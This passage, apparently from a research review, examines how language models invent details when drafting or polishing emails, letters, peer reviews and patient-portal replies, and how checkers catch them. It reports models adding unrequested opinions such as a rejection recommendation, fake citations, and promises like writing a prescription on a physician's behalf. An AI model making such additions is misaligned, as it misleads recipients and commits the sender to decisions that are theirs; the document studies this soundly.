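Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the test data. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They judged 6.7% of the labels to be wrong and another 9.1% of the claims to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the document supports the claim only if the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. They had already removed about 42% of their original examples because the statements were too unclear to verify, such as one about overpopulation that began with an unexplained "This". Emails often contain sentences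 like that, so a checker may be less accurate on real emails than on the cleaned-up claims.

Email assistants also tend to add the kind of error that is harder for checkers to catch. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models the full text of court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. Some claims contradicted the decision, and others added something it didn't mention, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or the date of a motion. The models accepted 4.3% of the contradictions as supported, but 15.4% of the additions. The rate for additions ranged from 3.7% for the best model to 48.8% for the worst, so the choice of checker matters a great deal. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write the false claims to be hard to catch, so these rates won't carry over to ordinary drafts. But the gap between contradictions and additions appeared in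 all seven models and is more likely to hold.

Some of the mistakes arose because models drew on outside knowledge. One decision cited a section of New York's traffic law by number without describing the offence. Models frequently accepted a claim that the offence was leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is what that section covers, even though the description wasn't in the decision. A checker could similarly accept "30-minute" because catch-ups usually last about that long, although this is an inference from law to email.

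### What these error rates mean for a batch of emails

A checker can be right most of the time and still raise mostly false alarms, because most claims in an ordinary email may be fine. Suppose, for illustration, that an email contains 8 claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported. The chance that all 8 are supported is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about 34% of emails would contain at least one unsupported claim. In practice, a vague request probably produces several unsupported claims at once, as it did with Dana. If the overall rate stayed at 5%, fewer than 34% of emails would then contain any, but those emails would contain more.

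Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims from these emails, of which 50 are unsupported, and is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It catches 45 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported ones, so 95 of its 140 flags, or 68%, are false alarms. The 1,000 claims come from 125 emails, so the sender sees more than one flag per email on average.

In general, let $u$ be the share of claims that are unsupported, $d$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then

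$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{ud}{ud + (1-u)f}.$$

| Per 1,000 claims (illustrative) | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% unsupported, checker right 90% of the time | 140 | 45 | 32% | 5 |
| 5% unsupported, Hobbs and Hinson's measured rates | 211 | 39 | 18% | 11 |
| 30% unsupported, checker right 90% of the time | 340 | 270 | 79% | 30 |

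If the checker caught all 50 unsupported claims in the first row, the share of correct flags would rise only from 32% to 34%. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 49%. The last row suggests that a checker is much more useful on emails written from vague requests, where a larger share of the claims is likely to be unsupported.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with academic references. They take 2% as a realistic share of invented references at a conference, and at that rate only one in 6 to 10 flags from the best independent checkers is correct. They conclude that whether a conference can use a checker depends mostly on its false alarms. A sender can dismiss a false alarm about their own meeting faster than a reviewer can look up a reference. But people who have to dismiss false alarms in almost every email may stop reading the flags.

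An unreliable checker can still help estimate how common unsupported details are, because researchers can correct the total for the checker's known errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) multiplies the number of flags by the checker's *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct) and divides by its *recall* (the share of errors that it catches). In the example, 140 flags, a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.9 give 140 × 0.32 / 0.9, or about 50, which is the true number of errors.

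This correction can mislead because precision depends on how common the errors are. On a test set where half of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would have a precision of 90%. The correction would then turn 140 flags into an estimate of 140 unsupported claims, nearly three times the true number. The multilingual study measured precision on passages with errors deliberately inserted using GPT-4, so its estimates, which averaged 7% to 12% of the generated text depending on the model, may be too high.

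### When every draft contains the same invention

Software can also look for invented details without any sources, by having the model write the same email several times and treating anything that changes between drafts as suspect. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes several versions of this method, including SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, and others that rephrase the question each time. According to *SAC3* (2023), the method assumes that a model gives similar answers when it has the relevant information and conflicting ones when it doesn't.

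Comparing several drafts could work well for some details in the message to Dana. Five drafts might give the reason as a client call, a sick child, a cancelled train, a scheduling conflict and another client call, which would strongly suggest that the model was making it up. But all five might also describe the meeting as half an hour long. If a model writes "30-minute" in 95% of its drafts, five drafts will all include it with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so about three times in four the comparison gives no warning. Agreement between drafts measures how consistently the model writes a detail, which can be high even when the detail is a guess.

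*SAC3* pointed out in 2023 that models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how this affects error detection. They asked models quiz questions and drew 15 extra answers to each. They separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied, and tested a method that detects errors by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. Its score was the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on repeated ones.

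Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones. Checking with a second model helped, because different models tended to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. This advantage may not carry over to email. A wrong quiz answer can be specific to one model, but two models trained on similar office messages would probably both guess half an hour.

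Programming tasks offer a closer parallel to an underspecified email request, because researchers can remove information from them and measure the effect. In an experiment reported in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each incomplete task description. These programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written from complete descriptions, so comparing them gives some warning on average. But for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs did the same thing, so nothing in them showed that the description was incomplete.

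Training on people's preferences seems to make models more uniform. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. After this training, models' repeated answers to 40% to 79% of the questions all had the same meaning. This is fine when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, comparing the answers won't reveal the error. The paper mainly covers another default, the tendency of models to reuse the same few names for fictional characters, such as Elara. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tested 20 models and found that the larger, more capable models in a family tended to give less varied responses. If newer models continue this trend, comparing drafts will become less useful for spotting their defaults.

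### Private mail and invented people

Researchers could learn more about this by studying real emails alongside the calendars and circumstances behind them. But those records are private, and mailboxes also contain messages from people who never agreed to take part in a study.

The best-known exception is the Enron corpus, roughly half a million emails from about 150 employees of the American energy company. The US energy regulator released them in 2003 after investigating Enron. They are real office emails, but they all come from one company and are more than twenty years old, and current models were probably trained on many of them. They also contain only what people wrote, so if an Enron manager cancelled a meeting because of a client call, a researcher usually can't find out whether there was a call, or what else the manager might reasonably have written.

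The alternative is to invent the people, as Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) did in *P-ContextBench*, a benchmark with 100 of them. They started with short profiles that reflect the US population and had a language model answer more than 100 interview questions about each person's life, work, health and habits. From the answers they extracted 10,088 facts. The model then wrote chat messages and calendar entries that hint at these facts without stating them, for example by mentioning trips to a pharmacy instead of naming a disease. A second model tried to work out the facts from the hints alone. If it couldn't do so with high confidence, or if the hints gave the answer away, the first model had to write new ones. The researchers then mixed the hints with ordinary messages and appointments.

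They then gave five models the complete logs and 4,810 questions and requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, scoring 94.8% on questions that needed one fact from one app but 64.2% on requests where it had to consider a personal constraint, such as a user with diabetes asking it to buy chocolate. It earned full marks in all three attempts on only 4.8% of those requests. When models failed to describe a person's current situation correctly, the main problem was a missing fact in 81% of cases and a wrong inference in 10%. So even when the records contain the relevant facts, a model may not use all of them.

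PAPerBench, the benchmark in Gu's *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026), tests invented details more directly. Gu used the model Qwen3-235B to expand about 2,000 invented profiles into background texts containing each person's preferences and requirements. The model being tested gets one of these texts with a vague request, such as asking for a few communication modules for a project, and has to choose the best of five responses. One fits both the request and the background. The others each have one flaw, such as leaving out a requirement, ignoring the background, or adding an unsupported detail like the name of a fictional project.

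Models did worse as the background grew. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 79.4% of the time with about 1,000 tokens of background (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads) and 58.1% with 128,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 66.4% to 49.0%. At the shortest length, 51% of Qwen3-235B's wrong choices were the response with the invented detail, compared with 11% of Gemini's. Qwen's higher share might partly reflect a preference for its own writing, because Gu used the same kind of model to create the flawed responses. The test measures whether a model can recognize an invented detail among five options, but a model that can do so might still add one when writing an email.

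Researchers know the facts about people they invent, so they can check whether a statement is true as well as whether the sources support it. But Brown and colleagues kept only facts that another model could recover from the messages and calendars. This makes the test fair, but it excludes facts that left no trace in those records, and the sender's real reason for missing Thursday may be one of them.

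Invented senders may also be too predictable. If a language model fills a calendar with half-hour catch-ups because that is what it usually writes, another model that guesses a meeting will last 30 minutes will be right more often than it would be with real people. Commitments are even harder to simulate. A researcher can specify that an invented sender prefers Tuesdays, but a real sender may not have a preference until the draft suggests a day.

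## Laboratory tests of drafting and rewriting

In a laboratory test, researchers know what they gave the model, so they can see what it added even when nobody can tell whether the addition is true. Very few of these tests have used email. Most used related writing, such as letters, essays and reviews, and their results range from no inventions in 135 letters to whole paragraphs of invented praise. Much of this variation arises because the researchers gave the models different amounts of information and different instructions, and counted different things as additions.

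### The patio and the Facebook post

LaMPost, the 2022 prototype that Goodman and colleagues tested, ran on LaMDA, a language model Google built for conversation. Writers selected a passage of their email, typed an instruction such as "to be more formal", and chose from up to 15 rewrites. LaMPost produced these by sending LaMDA the passage, the surrounding text and a few examples of good rewrites. The 19 participants, all adults with dyslexia, each had 25 minutes to write emails they had been meaning to write.

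Thirteen participants complained that the rewrites were inaccurate or noisy, but not all of these complaints were about invented details. Some rewrites ignored the instruction, some barely changed the original, and two participants noticed that rewrites had dropped important details.

One participant found the words "Maybe that nice patio you were telling me about" in a rewrite of a text that didn't mention a patio. He deleted that option, but wondered where the system had got the patio from and whether he would catch the next such mistake. Another participant was telling a friend about local schools, and a rewrite added "I've also posted on local Facebook." The participant, who would never be on Facebook, found this unnerving and used the word "gaslight" to describe it, but then thought Facebook would be a good place to ask.

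The patio is invented shared history, and the Facebook post is a claim about an action. The patio would probably puzzle the recipient, who would know the two friends had never talked about one. But the recipient would have no reason to doubt the Facebook post, so only the sender could catch that mistake.

LaMPost's suggestions could also contradict the email. One participant wrote to tell someone they would not be invited, and the tool proposed a subject line that began "Invitation to", followed by the person's name.

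Even so, the participants rated the rewriting feature's usefulness at 5.26 out of 7 on average, and nine of them picked it as the most useful part of the tool. One participant, who has trouble judging the tone of a text, said he would therefore accept whatever the tool offered. His worry was about tone, but the people who rely most on a rewrite may also have the most trouble checking it for other changes.

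The 13 complaints count people, not rewrites, so they don't show how often the model invented details. Offering 15 options also made inventions easier to avoid, since a user could reject the version with the patio and pick another, although 11 participants found so many options too much to read. A user who is shown a single draft has no other version to compare it with. Google has long since replaced LaMDA with its Gemini models, so the study is now useful for understanding how people react to invented details, but not for estimating how common they are.

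### Polishing that adds new opinions

Much newer models can still add content when asked only to tidy up a text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) came across this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, while studying whether detection software can distinguish AI-polished peer reviews from AI-written ones. Several scientific conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to have AI write them. The researchers collected reviews written between 2013 and 2017, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and had language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, improve the grammar and clarity.

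Sometimes the polished review contained points that the reviewer had never made. This was more likely when the prompt included the paper under review, didn't say to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit above the length of the original. The models tended to write up to the limit, so they added material to fill the extra space.

In Saha and colleagues' example, the reviewer liked some of the results and asked whether the training used small batches of data. The prompt asked the model to polish the review but didn't tell it to preserve the content. The polished version recommended rejecting the paper, asked for more detailed experiments, called one design choice "somewhat arbitrary" and suggested discussing another line of research. None of this is in the printed excerpt of the original. The recommendation to reject is especially serious because, like the proposal to meet Dana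 on Tuesday, it is a decision that belongs to the writer.

Saha and colleagues started with prompts that had all three safeguards, then removed the safeguards one at a time. They used Gemini to check whether each polished review contained technical information that was not in the original. Additions were more common with the looser prompts. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled around 20% of the reviews with inadvertently added content as AI-written, compared with 3.1% of reviews polished with all three safeguards. When the researchers read the safeguarded reviews that the detectors had flagged, they found no new technical content.

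A careful prompt helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the improvement comes from the instruction to preserve content. It removes the features in sequence, so each step starts from a prompt that earlier steps have already changed. The instruction might account for most of the improvement, or it might add little once the paper is removed and the length is under control.

A model can invent details even when no information is missing. The reviewer's text was complete, yet attaching the paper made the model add more to it. Some of these additions may have been correct criticisms of the paper, but the reviewer had not made them. The same could happen in email when an assistant with access to the mailbox polishes a finished message. It might add a project deadline that the sender had chosen not to mention, and a support checker would approve it because the deadline really is in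 an earlier thread. This is an inference, since no one seems to have tested it with email.

Gemini's judgments are an imperfect measure. Saha and colleagues told it to ignore anything new in the summary of the paper and to look only for technical information, so a polite sentence about how much the reviewer enjoyed the paper wouldn't count. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its judgments, half of them positive, and found 88% correct. The two also disagreed with each other fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a rewrite says something new is apparently difficult even with both texts side by side.

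### References that the essay never had

In Saha and colleagues' study, a model could add material even when asked only to polish a text. A request to improve the text gives the model more freedom. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six models with freely available weights to improve argumentative texts, including student essays and arguments of a few sentences. They measured the changes with 57 automatic scores and also read ten texts from each collection, all rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

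When an original essay cited references, the model sometimes added invented ones. Huber and Niklaus describe this as part of a wider tendency to copy the style of the original. The behavior fits the explanation from pretraining, because another citation is a likely continuation of a text that already contains some. In the same way, a model rewriting an email that gives one reason for a delay might add a second, invented reason.

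Huber and Niklaus don't give a rate for the invented references, but their other measurements suggest where additions tend to appear. The model rarely wrote entirely new sentences, adding between 0.05 and 0.47 per text depending on the collection. It mostly merged or reworded existing sentences. Yet the very short arguments grew by about 40% on average across the models, while the longer essays shrank. Huber and Niklaus think the models were adding detail to texts that seemed too thin. Llama also used many more appositions, which are phrases that add information about a noun. In an email, an apposition could turn "I spoke to Priya" into "I spoke to Priya, our new head of finance", a change that a person skimming for new sentences would miss.

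Most emails are closer in length to the short arguments than to the essays, so asking a model to improve a two-line email may be riskier than asking it to improve a two-page report. This is a guess from one study of older models, and a text that grows longer may only be wordier, with no invented details.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that rewriting largely preserved the texts' meaning, but the made-up references are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They noticed the references by reading the texts; their automatic scores covered features such as vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and persuasiveness. In a separate blind comparison, two reviewers preferred the improved version 79% of the time. A reader comparing two essays for quality can't easily see that a reference is fake, and the reference may even make the essay look better researched.

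### Letters written with all the facts

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. In a prior authorization letter, a doctor asks an American health insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Awan and Raza wrote 45 fictional cases in five medical specialties and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write one letter per case, 135 in all. The prompt included the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and every earlier treatment with its dosage, duration and outcome.

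Awan and Raza report no clinical hallucinations in any of the letters, which they checked for invented drugs, clinical trials, test results and insurance rules, and for wrong diagnosis codes. The models also reproduced the supplied facts almost perfectly. These results are consistent with the idea that models invent details mainly to fill gaps, because the prompt left few clinical gaps. Awan and Raza warn that inventions would probably be more common with incomplete records.

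However, they compared only five letters with the case files in detail. Even if 20% of the letters contained an invention, five random letters would all be clean about a third of the time, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. They also audited their grading program's scores line by line, but mainly to find correct content that the program had failed to credit. All 62 corrections raised a score. A clean result for all 135 letters would be strong evidence of a low rate, but the detailed check of five letters is much weaker evidence.

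The letters also contained much that the prompt, as described, didn't supply. In 114 of the 135, the model offered a "peer-to-peer" review, a conversation between the doctor and a physician who works for the insurer. GPT-4o did this in 42 of its 45 letters, Gemini in 44 and Claude in 28. Awan and Raza regard the offer as formulaic closing language. It is formulaic, but it is also a commitment, because the insurer could hold the doctor to it. If the insurer accepted, the doctor would have to find time for the call.

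Twelve of Claude's letters also requested a specific period of coverage. Awan and Raza count this as a strength, and criticize the other two models for never doing it, because insurers expect this information. A letter without it is less useful, as they say, but the doctor should decide how long a patient receives a drug, so a model that fills in the period by itself makes the letter more complete but less reliable. Awan and Raza propose having ordinary software insert such items from medical and insurance databases.

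The scoring has a similar flaw. To get full marks for structure, a letter needed a date, the doctor's details and a signature block, but the prompt didn't include the doctor's name. A model could meet this requirement by making up a name or by using a *placeholder*, a marked blank such as [physician name] for the writer to fill in. A check that the section is present gives both the same score, even though only the placeholder is safe.

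Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, left more for the model to supply. They gave 29 fictional cases of kidney disease to ChatGPT-5 and told it to choose the diagnosis codes and cite at least one source with a link. Two researchers independently reviewed every letter and found wrong codes in six and faulty references in two, one of which relied on data about a different drug. Another letter, for a phosphate-lowering drug, cited a trial of an anaemia treatment, which the researchers counted as a false statement.

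In the two studies, the models copied the codes reliably when they had them, but got about a fifth of the letters wrong when they had to choose the codes. Most of the wrong codes gave a more advanced stage of kidney disease than the patient's test results indicated. Those results were in the prompt, so the model misapplied information it already had. The studies are also hard to compare directly because Aiumtrakul and colleagues used a different model and checked every letter, so they were more likely to find mistakes.

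Neither study varied how much information the model was given while keeping everything else the same. The experiments on underspecified requests did, but for other kinds of task. For letters, the effect of missing facts can so far be judged only by comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

### Praise for a student nobody described

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write recommendation letters from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. The letters included details that were not in the prompts. ChatGPT praised Kelly, a 22-year-old student at UCLA, for her "exceptional academic performance" and her contribution to group projects. It described Joseph, also a 22-year-old student at UCLA, as a volunteer, a member of engineering clubs and a "natural leader".

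The prompt arguably more or less required invention, because a recommendation letter has to recommend somebody. The researchers therefore also gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, short biographies adapted from Wikipedia. They swapped names and pronouns to create pairs of biographies that differed only in gender, and collected more than 10,000 letters.

The models still added material. A letter for a woman mentioned her "easygoing nature", while the letter for a man with an otherwise identical biography mentioned his "natural talent". The difference must therefore have come from the models' associations or from chance, and chance can't easily explain a pattern across thousands of letters.

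To study the additions separately, Wan and colleagues used a smaller language model to check whether each sentence followed from the biography, and counted those that didn't as hallucinations. In ChatGPT's letters for men, these sentences were more formal and more positive than the letters as a whole. In its letters for women, they used less language of leadership and initiative. So the invented parts were more stereotyped than the rest. Similarly, an email assistant that has to make up a reason for missing a meeting might give childcare for one sender and a client call for another. Wan and colleagues didn't test this, and current models may behave differently from those of 2023.

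Their definition of a hallucination is very strict, because it includes any sentence that doesn't follow from the biography. "I have no doubt that she will succeed" and "I am pleased to recommend her" would both count, as would something in nearly every letter by an honest human referee.

### One email, several counts

The studies define an invented detail differently, so their rules give very different totals for the message to Dana. It has three sentences after the greeting and, as counted earlier, six claims that the request doesn't support.

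| Study | What counts as an addition | Additions in the message to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Any sentence that doesn't follow from the supplied text | All three sentences |
| Huber and Niklaus (sentence count) | A sentence with no counterpart in the original | Probably one, about looking forward to the meeting |
| Saha and colleagues | New technical information | Probably none |
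| Awan and Raza | Invented drugs, trials, clinical data or insurance rules, or a wrong diagnosis code | None |

Each rule suits the study that used it. An insurer, for example, cares far more about an invented drug trial than about a warm closing line. But the same draft can have a hallucination rate of zero under one rule and a high rate under another, so it makes no sense to average the rates from these studies or to rank models across them.

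A test for email would need its own rule for counting reasons, durations, shared history and commitments, including those inside a question or a subordinate clause, while leaving out greetings and good wishes. It would also need to compare each draft with everything the user had supplied, and to run the same requests with and without the missing facts. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this.

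*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) provides the closest figure. It sorted real conversations between people and language models by topic and calculated a hallucination rate for each. The rate for "Professional Emails & Business Writing" was 17.07%, well below the 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates and times, and slightly above the 14.29% for casual conversation.

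The 17.07% figure does not establish that one in six AI-written emails contains a hallucination, because the category also includes other business writing and may be small. The smallest sample that gives this percentage is 41 cases, 7 of them with hallucinations. If that is the true count, sampling error alone would allow a rate from about 9% to 31%. The researchers were also reading strangers' conversations, so they could not easily check private facts. Unless they marked every detail that the user hadn't supplied, they would have missed most of the additions in the message to Dana.

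## Drafted replies in hospitals and other workplaces

Most of what researchers know about AI-drafted correspondence in daily use comes from American hospitals. Patients write to their doctors through a *patient portal*, a secure website or app linked to the hospital's records, and since 2023 some hospitals have used language models to draft the replies. The software keeps the patient's message, the draft and the reply that was sent, so researchers can compare all three. The medical record contains many of the facts a reply might mention, whereas no record exists for much of the message to Dana. Because a clinician has to approve every reply, researchers can also study how clinicians review the drafts.

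Hospitals want the drafts because their staff are short of time. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024), primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds per message.

### From the patient's message to the draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI drafted replies to patients at Stanford in the summer of 2023. The hospital passed incoming messages to Epic, the company that makes its record-keeping software. Messages didn't get a draft if they had attachments, weren't in English or came from someone writing on a patient's behalf. A cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the rest into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which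 the software filled in with the patient's message, basic data such as name, age, department and allergies, and the last clinic note. GPT-4 then wrote the draft. The clinician saw it with the patient's message and could click one button to start from the draft or another to start from a blank reply.

The University of California San Diego used the same vendor's tool, as Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. A draft usually appeared within a minute. By default, a reply ended with a notice that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. One draft in the paper already contains this notice, with an Epic employee's name, before any physician has reviewed or edited the text. The notice comes from a template, so the model didn't invent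 it, but it is true only if the physician then reviews and edits the draft.

Other hospitals gave the model less information. At Ohio State University, the model always received the patient's preferred name and pharmacy. For general questions it also received age, allergies and future appointments, and for clerical requests it received medications, employer and recent test results. It never received clinic notes. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, attribute these limits to privacy concerns, the cost of sending more text to the model, and technical restrictions. So if the sorting software classed a message as general, the model answered it without any test results, even if the patient was asking about one.

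### How much clinicians used the drafts

At Stanford, 162 clinicians had access to the drafts for five weeks. They replied to 12,844 messages, 9,621 of which came with a draft, and the average clinician started from the draft 20% of the time. That average counts a pharmacist with 30 replies as much as a nurse with 250. The share of all available drafts that were used was lower, about 14%, because clinicians with more messages tended to use a smaller share of their drafts. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and nurses used 11%.

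*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covers 21,323 drafts produced in Colorado over about six months. Staff used 2,596 of them, or 12%. That is a percentage of all drafts the model produced, while Stanford's figure is a percentage of only the messages that got a reply, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The San Diego study has the best design of the three. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who didn't get them at all.

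| | Stanford | San Diego | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with drafts | 162 | 52 | 166 |
| Share of drafts used | 20% (average per clinician) | Not reported | 12% (all drafts) |
| Time reading | No clear change | 21.8% longer | Not reported |
| Time writing | No clear change | No clear change | Not reported |
| Length of replies | Not reported | 17.9% longer | Not reported |

The drafts didn't measurably save time, but the Stanford clinicians' average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion scores fell too. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Still, it is plausible that editing a draft is less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes just as long.

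Reading time in San Diego rose surprisingly little with the drafts. In the group that got them first, the median went from 26 to 31 seconds. Two of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print run to 103 and 160 words, which would take about 26 and 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Some physicians probably ignored the drafts. Others may have skimmed them, or read them after clicking the button, when the software was already counting the time as writing. These figures don't suggest that physicians spent long looking things up in the record.

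Clinicians who used a draft usually changed it. In Colorado, only 5 of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians who answered a survey agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. In another deployment, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts overall and only 2.6% with little or no editing (cited in Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). At a follow-up, after nurses had joined, use had risen to 35.8%.

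Hu and colleagues found 23 studies, seven in working hospitals and 16 in simulations. The drafts were generally about as good as human replies and often more empathetic, but every study that compared lengths found them considerably longer. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, counted 35 studies by September 2025 and reached much the same conclusions: use was low, editing was almost always needed, and time savings were inconsistent. The two reviews share several authors and cover many of the same studies, so the second isn't independent confirmation. Both mostly describe GPT-4 and older models.

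Results on newer models are mixed. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 selected messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from two systems managed by the institution, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing. But Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or establish that the replies were safe.

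A Dartmouth team reached a less favorable conclusion in July 2026, after comparing drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models with replies doctors had sent. The messages came from 10,105 primary care patients. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the drafts frequently introduced errors and extraneous details, and that editing one could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) says the drafts also often missed clinical context. Primary care messages cover a wider range of topics than 51 selected questions about radiotherapy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

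### Promises the doctor hadn't made

Researchers measured clicks and time in these deployments, but none reported how many drafts contained an invented appointment, test result or action. The best evidence comes from a few drafts they published in full.

In one San Diego example, a patient wrote about a prescription, a recent COVID vaccine, upcoming lab tests and a trip to Thailand. The draft made several commitments on the physician's behalf, and the physician changed each one before sending the reply.

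| In the draft | In the physician's reply |
|---|---|
| "I can write a new prescription for that dosage" | A worry that the dose is fairly high, and a question about what the patient thinks |
| "I'll make sure to add that information to your chart" | They can add it when the patient comes in |
| "I will review your records" | The physician has reviewed them and thinks no tests are necessary before the appointment |

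The physician sent the pleasantries unchanged, including a wish for safe travels. Every line in the left-hand column is a commitment that the model could not carry out. The first is the most serious because it offers a dose that the physician had doubts about, although the draft went on to recommend an appointment to discuss it. In the last, the physician replaced a promise to do some work with the result of that work.

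Another draft told a patient with a sore elbow that no test results were available, and mentioned an appointment on a particular date. The physician dropped the sentence about results and advised the patient to "make or keep" the appointment. That wording works whether or not the appointment existed, so a reader would need the patient's record to find out.

In one of the Colorado examples, a patient wanted to send the doctor a holiday gift basket and asked for an address. The draft thanked the patient and declined on the doctor's behalf, saying that a health care provider "cannot accept personal gifts." English and colleagues call the response appropriate in their notes on the example, but they point out elsewhere that the American Medical Association's code of ethics permits gifts in limited circumstances, so the rule doesn't exist in the form the draft gave. The draft is also very well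 written, and a busy doctor could easily send it.

A detail can also look invented when it isn't. One patient wrote only that her hot flashes had subsided, and the draft encouraged her to continue with "the plant-based diet". Anyone comparing the draft with her message would mark the diet as unsupported, but the doctor had suggested one in the last note. That suggestion doesn't establish that she ever started the diet, as "continue" implies.

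In a simulation, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, found that GPT-4's drafts for cancer patients were less likely than the doctors' own replies to describe something the clinician would do. The drafts contained more general education and advice on self-care. How often a model makes such promises therefore seems to depend on the messages and the prompt, and a few printed examples can't show what is typical.

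### When the model can't see the notes

Lee and colleagues most closely examine what happens when a model is given little of the patient's record. Two physicians read 201 drafts that GPT-3.5 had written in reply to real patient messages at Ohio State, after several rounds of improving the prompts. They found at least one limitation in 73% of the drafts. Limitations included weak expressions of sympathy and redundant questions, so this figure covers much more than invented details.

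The most common reason the physicians gave for finding a draft's information unsuitable was that it didn't answer the patient's question. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information relevant to donating blood. They counted 32 of the 201 drafts (16%) as making inaccurate claims or assumptions about how the clinic works, and 21 (10%) as containing incorrect information. A draft could be in both groups, and one physician's judgment was enough to put it there.

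The claims about clinic procedures fit the pretraining explanation particularly well. A model is trained on many descriptions of how clinics handle refills and forms, but it has no information about how a particular clinic does it unless someone puts the procedure in the prompt. Access to the patient's notes wouldn't necessarily help, because doctors don't usually record their office's routines there. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model local policies as well as more of the chart.

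Missing context affected the Colorado drafts too. A patient with unusual nasal discharge already had an appointment on the 20th and asked whether to do anything before then. The draft raised the possibility of a leak of fluid from around the brain and recommended coming in as soon as possible. English and colleagues thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant here, and explained that the model had no information about what kind of clinic it was writing for. During the project they began to include the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note, which made some replies useful, but they also changed the prompts in other ways, so the effect of the notes alone is unknown.

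Lee and colleagues' figures probably leave out some invented details. Their two reviewers saw the patient's message and the draft but no other clinical information, and assumed that whatever the draft took from the record was accurate. If a draft had mentioned an appointment that didn't exist, they would have had no reason to flag it.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 sets of message, draft and final reply at Stanford from late 2024 and early 2025. A physician with access to the available record information reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57. Most were errors of clinical reasoning, a category that includes recommendations that don't fit the clinic's workflow.

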